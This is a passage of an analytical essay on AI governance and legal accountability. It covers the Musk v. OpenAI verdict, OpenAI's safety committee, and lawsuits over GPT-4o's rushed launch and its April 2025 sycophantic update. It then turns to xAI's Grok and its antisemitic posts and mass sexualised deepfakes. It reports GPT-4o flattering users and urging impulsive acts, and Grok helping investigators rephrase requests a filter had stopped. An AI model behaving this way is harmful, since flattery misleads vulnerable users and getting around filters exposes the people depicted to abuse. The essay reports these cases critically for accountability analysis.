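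On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed the claims. The limit was three years, and the jurors evidently thought Musk had known about the conduct for longer than that. Musk had told the court that suspecting a theft was different from seeing one, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Other plaintiffs may face the same difficulty, because an AI company can change its structure gradually over several years, and somebody who waits to see whether the change does harm may lose the right to sue over it.

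The jury did not reach the question of whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the jury also did not consider OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its employees for a rival business. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk's lawyers announced an appeal, which the judge suggested would be difficult. An antitrust claim about how OpenAI and Microsoft had raised money was still unresolved in May.

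Altman kept his job and paid no damages, but the case made him, Toner, McCauley, Murati and Sutskever testify under oath about events that OpenAI had covered in a short summary. The lawyers also obtained records of Altman's personal investments. *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the company, puts his stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion. It also reports that a House of Representatives committee has opened an investigation and that ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look into his dealings. Like Bovens's ombudsmen, the court imposed no sanction itself, but the case may have produced evidence for bodies that can.

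### Why the board could not make the dismissal stick

OpenAI's board had as strong a legal power to dismiss its chief executive as General Motors had to replace Cruise's managers, but the board controlled almost nothing that made OpenAI valuable. When GM acted, Cruise's cars were already off the road and its employees had little leverage over GM.

The staff mattered most, because a few hundred people knew how to build OpenAI's models and they could resign together. A mass resignation is normally hard to organise because each employee risks leaving while everybody else stays. The letter reduced that risk by showing how many others had signed, and Microsoft reduced it further by offering them jobs. Microsoft also supplied much of the computing power OpenAI depended on. Even if the directors kept their authority over OpenAI, most of its staff could move to Microsoft, where the nonprofit board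 would have no say over their work.

The board also left others to explain its decision, because it made an accusation in its statement without giving employees any supporting facts. McCauley testified that she and other directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Even Murati, whom the directors had just put in charge, pressed them for a fuller justification.

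WilmerHale's findings support the view that the board failed through poor execution. On this view, the directors should have finished their inquiry, put the allegations to Altman, secured Murati's support and prepared Microsoft before announcing anything. They could then have published some of their evidence with the decision. Wade and Bach, writing within a week of the dismissal, thought the directors' clumsiness did not make them wrong to act. If the majority really believed Altman was taking OpenAI away from its mission, it was their job to intervene.

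Any board would arguably have lost. The preparations that WilmerHale found missing would have been risky, since a warning to Microsoft or senior staff would probably have reached Altman and given him time to organise. Microsoft also had billions of dollars at stake and little reason to help. Better evidence might not have persuaded the staff either, since a fuller public explanation would have told them roughly what Sutskever and Murati already knew, and both of them ended up backing Altman. Sutskever had written the memo, but he signed the letter for Altman's return to try to save the company from destruction. Murati has sworn that Altman deceived her, but she still wanted him to remain chief executive. She testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

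This makes the second explanation more convincing, at least for a dismissal over candour. Cruise's critics had a video of an injured woman, while OpenAI's directors had a pattern of behaviour that two reporters later needed about 16,000 words to describe, and could not point to a single decision that had caused harm. A better-prepared board might have kept enough of its staff to survive if it had had a dated release, a known victim and a document showing that Altman had ignored a warning. It would still have needed Microsoft to support the dismissal or stay out of it.

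Wade and Bach expected safety to suffer. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified that the replacement directors did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. In 2024 OpenAI told her it was closing her team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence, and another team that worked on keeping such systems under human control. The outcome of November 2023 may have made those decisions easier, but the company was also becoming more commercial for other reasons, and her testimony does not show how much each contributed.

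### The agreements of October 2025

OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC, in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, had reviewed the plan for about a year and attached conditions. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the company and received a stake then worth about $130 billion.

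Under a memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation had a year to appoint another director who did not also sit on the company's board, and it had to give its Safety and Security Committee enough staff and resources. An outside official can ask whether OpenAI has kept to these terms, which was not the case with the 2023 arrangement.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. Two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards in July 2026. The critics call this overlap a structural conflict of interest, because the directors who are supposed to protect the mission from commercial pressure are also responsible for the commercial company. They have a point, since most of the Foundation's directors will be reviewing company decisions they have already had a part in. But the overlap may also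 keep them better informed, because they attend the company's board meetings. In 2023 the independent directors complained that they heard too little about the business.

The directors' financial interests have also changed. In 2023 the independent directors held no equity in OpenAI. Two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo held personal stakes, according to the same critics. A director with such a conflict could lose the protection of the business judgment rule.

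### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the Foundation's board and has authority over safety and security practices throughout OpenAI, including at the company. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, chairs it. Altman was once a member but left in September 2024, when OpenAI made the committee independent of management. The committee can halt a model's release, and Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) describes its authority over releases as final.

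The committee's power to halt releases avoids some of what went wrong in 2023. It can stop one model without dismissing anybody, and employees are much less likely to resign together over a three-week delay than over the loss of their chief executive. But the committee still has to know that there is a reason to stop a release, and its veto would be of no use if it believed managers who wrongly said a model needed no review.

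Outsiders also find it hard to judge how the committee uses its power. If it blocked a model that OpenAI had not yet announced, nobody outside would know unless the company disclosed it. Even when OpenAI announces a delay, the public may not learn whether the committee ordered it or management had already decided to wait. Not For Private Gain, a coalition that has campaigned over the restructuring, has questioned whether the Foundation gives the committee the staff and resources that the memorandum requires.

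On 9 September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI systems with human interests. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the same problem, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. He had warned that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. The appointment came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed the breach at Hugging Face, and several weeks before the memorandum's deadline for another Foundation-only director. *OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the timing owed more to publicity than to good governance. That may be true, but Christiano's outspoken criticism of the industry makes it less likely that OpenAI chose him only for good publicity.

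Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano would join the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation gives him a smaller role at the company, as a non-voting observer. He can vote as a Foundation director and take part in the committee's decisions on releases, but he has no vote when the company's board decides on its budget or its chief executive.

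## GPT-4o, 2024 to 2026: a release decision and the lawsuits that name Sam Altman

OpenAI put GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and audio, into ChatGPT on 13 May 2024. Altman had regained his board seat two months earlier, and OpenAI did not make its Safety and Security Committee independent of management until four months after the launch. Families of users who died have since sued over the launch and named Altman as a defendant. Florida and Texas have also sued him, over ChatGPT's safety more generally. In a separate mistake in April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, then withdrew it within days.

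### The launch in May 2024

The plaintiffs blame competition with Google for the launch date. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* summarises complaints from November 2025, which allege that Altman learned Google would unveil its Gemini model on 14 May and ordered GPT-4o to launch a day earlier, cutting months of planned safety testing to one week. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also alleges that safety staff demanded more time to look for flaws and that Altman "personally overruled them".

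There is fairly good evidence that OpenAI hurried its tests of GPT-4o. According to Florida, the company's preparedness team, which checks models for catastrophic risks before release, later admitted that the process had been "squeezed" and was "not the best way to do it". The state also quotes a July 2024 press report in which an employee said that colleagues had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. Jan Leike, who led a team working on the control of very advanced AI, left OpenAI the week GPT-4o launched and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman publicly agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do", according to the Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a suit over the death of a 24-year-old user.

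There is much less evidence about Altman's own part. Florida cites the press for the employee's remark but gives no source for the claim that Altman overruled anyone. It says in its complaint that everything except the defendants' public statements rests on "information and belief", the phrase lawyers use when they think something is true but do not know it first-hand. The Carrier complaint repeats the allegation in similar words, which adds no support for it.

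The lawyers in the best-known case, brought by the Raine family, expect to do better at trial. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's *From homework help to suicide planning* (2025), they plan to submit evidence that the safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, quit over it. Sutskever had tried to remove Altman six months earlier, so he may have had other reasons to leave.

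Altman has defended early release in general, saying at a conference in April 2025 that OpenAI learns to build safe systems by deploying them "while the stakes are relatively low". He is partly right, because some faults appear only when millions of people use a model. But this approach works only if the company notices the harm and acts on it, and OpenAI's next mistake with GPT-4o was unusually easy to notice.

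### The update of April 2025

OpenAI regularly retrains the models in ChatGPT by scoring their answers and adjusting the models to produce more answers that score well. For the April update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour answers that agree with the user. A week after the update, OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believed this change and several others had together weakened the main score that kept flattery in check. The new version endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

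Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test that measured it.

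OpenAI gave more weight to the encouraging numbers than to a few testers' unease. In its review, it called this "the wrong call" and said it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) describes the withdrawal as a response to user complaints, and OpenAI says it was watching user feedback and internal signals.

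The review is unusually frank about the tests, but it attributes the decisions to "we" and doesn't name anyone who approved the update. OpenAI took responsibility for the mistake as an organisation, but no individual did so publicly. Outsiders cannot tell whether Altman knew about the testers' doubts.

Florida's complaint does not clearly separate the two decisions. It lists several people whom GPT-4o allegedly harmed, then quotes OpenAI's admission that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was talking about the April update. Adam Raine, the first person on the list, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before that update, so it cannot have contributed to his death. His family can still argue that earlier versions were sycophantic too, and OpenAI's long-running discussions of the risk would support that argument.

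### Raine v. OpenAI and the other families' suits

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 and submitted his chat logs as evidence, according to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*. The defendants are OpenAI, Altman and unnamed employees and investors. The family's *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint* includes claims of negligence and of strict product liability, which requires proof that a product was defective but not that its maker was careless.

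The parents want damages, including funeral costs and the financial support their son would have given them. They also want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents control over children's accounts and end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide, the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported.

In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed safeguards against conversations about self-harm in the months before Adam's death. Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME that this changed their theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages.

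Other families have brought similar cases. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 suits against OpenAI and Altman so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). The cases then paused until they had a trial judge. In August, almost a year after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

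A federal judge, Richard Seeborg, has let another suit that names Altman continue. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. His estate sued in federal court, and his mother's estate sued in state court. In April 2026, Seeborg rejected OpenAI's argument that the federal case should not go ahead alongside the state case, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The ruling did not decide what Altman did, and no ruling reported so far in these cases has decided whether he is personally liable.

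### Florida and Texas

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The complaint's ten counts include deceptive and unfair trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Florida left Altman out of the fraud count, which concerns the company's marketing of ChatGPT as safe for teenagers.

The state wants a permanent ban on collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent, and on misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks. It also wants damages and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law. Unlike Musk, it has not asked the court to remove Altman from his job.

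Uthmeier said the penalties could reach billions of dollars, according to LBC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over AI safety*. In a recent case against Meta, a New Mexico jury found 75,000 violations, and at that state's maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty was $375 million. At Florida's maximum, the penalty for the same number of violations would be $750 million, less than a tenth of one per cent of the $850 billion that Florida says OpenAI is worth.

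OpenAI replied that hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT every day for legitimate purposes and that the company works continuously to strengthen its safeguards. It then moved the case to federal court, arguing that the count about children's data depended on a federal privacy law. Florida called this a delaying tactic. Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, reported in September that a federal judge had sent the case back. The dispute over which court should hear the case had taken up its first three months. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), Florida asked later that month for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval.

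Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October 2026. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* summarises the case as a consumer-protection suit over harmful advice and a product addictive to children. Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, alleges that OpenAI put market dominance ahead of safety and released an undertrained chatbot without adequate guardrails. He wants financial penalties and a court order restricting the company's conduct. OpenAI replied that it had worked with experts to reduce the risks and would help Texas develop rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, which carried that reply, attributes the alleged choices to the company and mentions no specific act by Altman. California has also sued OpenAI but named no executive.

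### When an officer is personally liable

To hold Altman personally liable for harm caused by OpenAI, a plaintiff in an American court must generally show that he took part in the wrongful act, directed it or authorised it. Running the company is not enough, nor is having general authority over the people who did it, because a corporation is legally separate from its managers and its debts are not theirs. Managers are still liable for wrongs they commit themselves, just as a cyclist hit by a delivery driver can sue the driver as well as the employer. The details vary between states and statutes.

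An injured customer suing for negligence has to prove only carelessness, which is much easier than proving the near-conscious failure that Delaware requires shareholders to show. State of mind is also fairly easy to prove under Florida's consumer law, since a violation counts as wilful if the defendant knew or *should have known* that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. It is harder for the customer to connect a particular executive to the act and to show that the act caused the injury.

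Florida seems to have written its complaint with the participation test in mind. It alleges that Altman "actively and personally participated in creating, directing, delivering, or approving" the misconduct, and that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production. Both claims are too general to prove much, since most chief executives of software companies approve features. A court will want to know which decision he made, when he made it, and what he knew. The GPT-4o launch is the most specific example Florida gives.

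Altman could leave Florida's case on jurisdictional grounds, without anyone deciding what he did in May 2024. He lives in California, and a Florida court can judge him only if he has a sufficient connection to Florida. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* notes that his lawyers include a footnote in every federal filing to preserve the objection that he lacks this connection.

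### Did Altman overrule the safety team?

The best proof of the allegation that safety staff asked for more time and Altman refused would be a message from the testers explaining what they still had to check and a reply from Altman telling them to launch on 13 May anyway. That would show he knew about the objection and directed the release. Other useful documents would include the original testing plan, the launch calendar before and after OpenAI learned of Google's date, and the record of who approved the release. Leike, Sutskever, the heads of the testing teams and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, could testify about what they told Altman.

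The documents might instead show that Altman set the date in April, before anyone objected, and that a manager turned down the testers' request without telling him. A plaintiff would then argue that Altman authorised the shortened tests by setting the date, which is a plausible but weaker argument. If a committee chose the date and Altman only learned of it, the claim against him would probably fail, although the claim against OpenAI could continue.

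Florida relies heavily on Altman's reputation instead. It spends about nine pages on his management, going back to his first start-up, and draws on the New Yorker investigation and testimony from the Musk trial. One item resembles the evidence it needs for GPT-4o. In 2023, when colleagues checked Altman's claim that lawyers had exempted a model from safety review, OpenAI's general counsel allegedly replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression". Murati described a similar claim in court. But the general counsel's reply concerned a different model, and courts generally restrict the use of someone's past behaviour to prove that they acted the same way later. A similar message about GPT-4o may exist, and families and states can use their lawsuits to demand it. Tom's Hardware also reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026.

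Even if the message turns up, the Raines would still have to connect Altman's refusal to their son's death, which came almost eleven months after the launch. A two-month delay would have moved GPT-4o's release to July 2024, still almost nine months before he died. The extra testing therefore matters only if it would have found the danger and led OpenAI to change the model or keep it off the market.

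It is not obvious that more weeks of testing would have revealed the danger. In 2025 OpenAI said that the safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, though it also tested answers to questions about suicide. The Raines themselves argue that OpenAI tested almost entirely with isolated prompts, while the danger came from long conversations. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* quotes this part of their complaint. This is a serious criticism of OpenAI, but it weakens the case about the missing weeks of testing, because more time spent on the wrong tests might have found nothing. The family would need to show that the testers had planned, or would have invented, better tests.

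OpenAI had also made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness by early May 2025, so the version Adam Raine used was probably not quite the one that the safety team had a week to test. A defendant can point to other causes too. The encyclopedia entry on the case mentions that Raine had lost his place on a basketball team and had moved to online schooling when an illness got worse. A death can have several causes, so these facts do not rule out ChatGPT as one, but they make causation harder for a jury to decide. Each family also has to prove its own case. Judge Seeborg made a similar point about the Soelbergs, observing that whether GPT-4o caused the mother's death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused the son's suicide.

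The allegation about relaxed safeguards is easier to connect to the death than the plaintiffs' most specific claim about Altman. It concerns conversations about self-harm, and the safeguards were changed in the months before the death. However, the plaintiffs would have to prove separately that Altman had a part in that change, and a chief executive might never see a decision about a chatbot's instructions.

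Even a judgment against Altman might not cost him much money, because OpenAI could probably indemnify him if he had acted in good faith. Proof of intentional misconduct would make indemnification harder, so the Raines' change of theory may affect both the size of any award and how much of it Altman would have to pay himself.

### Four days and several years

Users got OpenAI to withdraw the April update four days after it finished releasing it, without help from lawyers or regulators. Anyone who opened ChatGPT could see the flattery, thousands could complain about the same fault at once, and OpenAI could easily go back to the previous version. None of this was true of the harm that the families allege, which happened in private conversations that other users never saw, though OpenAI could have. The Raines allege that the company could identify and stop dangerous conversations. If they are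 right, it cannot argue that it had no way to see the problem.

The withdrawal was a mild sanction. OpenAI suffered some embarrassment and had to explain itself, but its review mentions no penalty for anyone. The lawsuits could have more serious consequences, because courts can force Altman to testify and make OpenAI produce its records and compensate the families. So far, though, the rulings have mostly been about which court should hear what. An executive deciding whether to delay a launch would have to weigh losing a week to a rival now against a judgment several years away, which the company might pay instead of the executive.

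Neither has been shown to have changed how OpenAI decides when to release a model. After the April update, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and sycophancy as reasons to block a model's launch, even when its metrics were good. It also promised to give testers' impressions more weight and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. These promises were sensible and addressed the actual mistake. The best evidence that OpenAI had kept them would be a launch it delayed because testers disliked a model that scored well, but outsiders would rarely hear about such a delay.

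The lawsuits more plausibly changed the product. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, within weeks of the Raines asking for them in court, and later added age prediction, which applies stricter safeguards to accounts that probably belong to minors. The company may have been planning some of this already, and Florida objects that the parental controls work only if families choose to link their accounts. Both measures also apply to a chatbot already on the market, whereas the families complain that OpenAI launched GPT-4o too soon in May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 in April, so the suits had not obviously slowed its releases, though the dates don't show how carefully it tested either model.

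## Grok, 2025 and 2026: a developer whose owner controls the board

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched the chatbot Grok in 2023. People can use it in a separate app or on X, Musk's social media platform, where it answers in public posts. Grok published antisemitic remarks in July 2025, and around the following New Year it produced sexualised images of real people, including children, on a huge scale. OpenAI's directors at least managed to remove Altman for four days, but no independent board can remove Musk.

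### How Musk controls xAI, X and SpaceX

Musk merged X into xAI in March 2025, and xAI into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both mergers as deals between companies under common control, so Musk already controlled the companies before they merged. In October 2026 SpaceX renamed its AI business SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to NDTV's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*.

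SpaceX had to disclose how Musk's control works when it applied to list its shares on Nasdaq. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten. Musk held 12.3 per cent of Class A and 93.6 per cent of Class B, which gave him 85.1 per cent of the votes, as investingLive (2026) reported. Class B holders alone also elect and remove 51 per cent of the directors as long as any Class B share exists. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected to this in a letter to SpaceX.

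Musk is chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of SpaceX. Only Class B shareholders can remove him as a director, chief executive or chairman, according to Gujarat Samachar's *SpaceX IPO filing says only Elon Musk can remove Elon Musk* (2026). In *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, the law professors Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) call this an "ironclad commitment" to keep him, and note that he is not required to give the company any particular amount of his time in return. They also argue that SpaceX's charter and its choice to incorporate in Texas leave Musk unusually free to favour himself over other shareholders.

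Wang reported that SpaceX's filing provided for nine directors. They can ask Musk to explain a decision, but he can replace any director who tries to penalise him for it.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, X users noticed that Grok had started praising Hitler, complaining about "radical leftists with Ashkenazi surnames" and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk announced a new model, Grok 4, the next day, and over the following days xAI blamed the posts on bad code.

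Devin Kim, who worked at xAI at the time, disputes that explanation. He sued xAI and SpaceX in June 2026, claiming that xAI had fired him for raising safety concerns. According to Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), Kim and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, began studying Grok's political and racial bias in June 2025. Kim says he warned Jimmy Ba, the co-founder he reported to, that the model was biased, and that Ba resisted adding guardrails to Grok 4. He alleges that xAI then tried to counter the bias with clumsy instructions instead of fixing the model itself, and that these instructions caused the posts. Kim also says Musk's stated goal was for xAI's models to reject anything Musk saw as "woke".

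Both explanations could be true, since a chatbot's instructions are part of its software. But somebody decided to give the chatbot those instructions, and "bad code" suggests an accidental bug without mentioning that person. Kim does not say who wrote the instructions either.

Kim mostly blames Ba, not Musk, for the neglect of safety. He says that Musk expected xAI to follow the law and test its models properly, and that Musk once had to step in when Ba misrepresented a model to avoid tests that European rules required. On 12 September 2025 Kim updated Musk on the bias study. Three days later Ba fired Kim, who wrote to Musk that night asking for his job back and got no reply. Most of the safety team later left.

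eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns* notes that no court has tested these claims. It also helps Kim's case to present himself as loyal to Musk's instructions and Ba as the one who defied them. Even on Kim's account, though, Musk knew about the study, doubted that Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models, and could have reversed the dismissal. An owner who delegates safety to somebody he doubts is still responsible for leaving him in charge of it.

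### The sexualised images of January 2026

Grok's image tool, Grok Imagine, had a "spicy mode" preset that could generate nudity, and users of X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people. According to The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok*, the surge in sexualised images began on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok posted about 3 million sexualised images on X between 29 December and 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

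xAI had reasons to expect trouble. Kim says he complained about the lack of safety staff after xAI released an image model in December 2024. A year later little had changed, if Virginia's attorney general is right. In a lawsuit that FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* describes in detail, the state alleges that xAI had two or three people on its safety team before Grok Imagine's launch, and that Musk personally pressed staff to loosen the tool's limits as xAI trailed its rivals. Between September and December 2025 xAI itself sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected child exploitation to the national clearing house for such cases. According to the state, police could not at first use over 90 per cent of them, because xAI had left out basic details about users and their locations.

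X had also produced three annual risk reports under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to identify and reduce the dangers of their services. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of them assessed Grok and that one rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X or closely related to it. Musk controlled both X and Grok's developer, so it is hard to excuse the omission as a misunderstanding between them.

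In January Musk wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok, and that when somebody tricked it into doing something unexpected, "we fix the bug immediately". The first statement covers only nudity. Many of the pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear, so the statement could be true even if the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is correct.

The second is hard to reconcile with what happened. X introduced its first restriction on 8 January, eight days after the flood began. It limited image editing on X to paying subscribers but left the separate Grok app and website unchanged. According to Virginia, X's revenue from purchases in its mobile app rose 18 per cent in one day.

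In mid-January xAI blocked users from generating images of real people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Reuters journalists found in early February that Grok would still sexualise photographs even when they told it that the subjects had not consented. Virginia's investigators reported much the same in November, and added that Grok helped them rephrase requests that a filter had stopped.

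The company mainly blames users. *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes* (Gantert, 2026) reports the company's statement that people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards, and that it now screens every prompt and image. It has sued at least two users. Some people surely did work around the safeguards, but the total of 3 million images in eleven days suggests that this was not difficult for most users.

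### The official response

Paris prosecutors acted first. On 2 January they added the images to an existing investigation of X, according to a Hungarian report, itmania.hu's *Franciaország nyomozást indít az AI által lemeztelenített nők deepfake-jei ügyében*. The same report gives the maximum penalty for the offence as two years in prison and a €60,000 fine. Prosecutors searched X's Paris office on 3 February and summoned Musk for questioning, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The case also covers Holocaust denial by Grok.

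Musk did not turn up on 20 April. In May the prosecutors put investigating judges in charge and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation. If Musk ignores the judges too, they can issue a warrant that has the same effect as placing him under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). A formal investigation is a long way short of a conviction, but this is the one official case aimed at Musk himself, as the other authorities discussed here pursued his companies.

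Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) explains that Ofcom can fine X £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases can ask a court to have the site blocked. In October 2026 Ofcom said it had gathered extensive evidence and would now determine whether X had broken the law, but it had not yet issued even a provisional finding.

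The European Commission ordered X in early January to keep all its documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*. On 26 January the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform. El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026) reported that the Commission considered X's corrections insufficient and could impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of turnover. The investigation was still open on 3 December, in the same week that a separate European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect.

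In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, poor advertising records and obstacles to researchers, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). That fine did not concern Grok's images.

California also opened an investigation, which was still under way in April, according to The Jerusalem Post. Baltimore sued in March, and in November Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. All three suits rely on consumer protection law and accuse the companies of promoting Grok as safe when it wasn't. The Baltimore and Virginia complaints each name four companies but not Musk. Florida and Texas, by contrast, named Altman in their suits against OpenAI, although Musk's personal role in promoting Grok's image editing is much better documented than Altman's alleged role in cutting short GPT-4o's tests.

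Malaysia and Indonesia had already gone further by taking regulatory action in January, and SpaceX warned investors that inquiries into such images could lead to it losing access to certain markets, "which has occurred in the past", as The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reported. Outside those markets, the Commission's order to preserve documents was the only binding order these authorities were known to have made over the images by early December 2026. Neither Ofcom nor the Commission had fined X over them.

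California's DMV could stop Cruise quickly by suspending its permits, whereas Grok's developer needed no licence to launch an image tool. Ofcom must also let X respond to a provisional finding before making a final one. European regulators faced political pressure from the US too. Sarah Rogers, a US State Department official, accused Britain of considering a "Russia-style X ban", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. The US government later said it would join Musk's challenge to the €120 million fine (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). Nobody has shown that this pressure delayed the Grok investigations.

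### What made xAI change Grok

Paris prosecutors took up the images two days after the flood began, so public criticism was the only pressure on xAI for just two days. The subscriber limit of 8 January came one day before Ofcom's deadline, which suggests regulatory pressure. But the limit made little sense as a response to Ofcom, because an illegal image is just as illegal when a subscriber makes it. It made more sense as a way to look responsive while earning more from the feature.

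The mid-January block is better evidence that the law mattered. People around the world were disgusted by the images, but xAI promised to geoblock them only where they broke local law, as Fortune (2026) reported. A company responding mainly to its critics would have had little reason to limit the block to those places.

Ofcom also found during its investigation that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X changed its service in response. The clearest example of changes following a fine came in July 2026, when the Commission accepted X's remedies for the breaches behind the €120 million penalty, though those breaches did not involve Grok's images (Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026)).

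Embarrassment seems to have had less effect. After the antisemitic posts, Kim moved to safety work full-time, but he lost his job two months later. When Virginia warned the companies before suing, they declined to sign a voluntary promise to comply.

Commercial partners may also have influenced xAI. US lawmakers called on Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their app stores, which would have cut off new mobile users without any investigation. The threat of removal may well have worried Musk more than Ofcom did, but it does not explain the January changes very well. xAI first restricted X and left the separate Grok app alone, although Apple and Google could have removed that app too. Pressure from worldwide app stores also does not easily explain why xAI adopted different rules for different countries. Still, Apple and Google may have made demands in private, and SpaceX was about to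 buy xAI and offer shares to the public, so regulators probably do not deserve all the credit for the changes.

### Whether being identified with Grok restrained Musk

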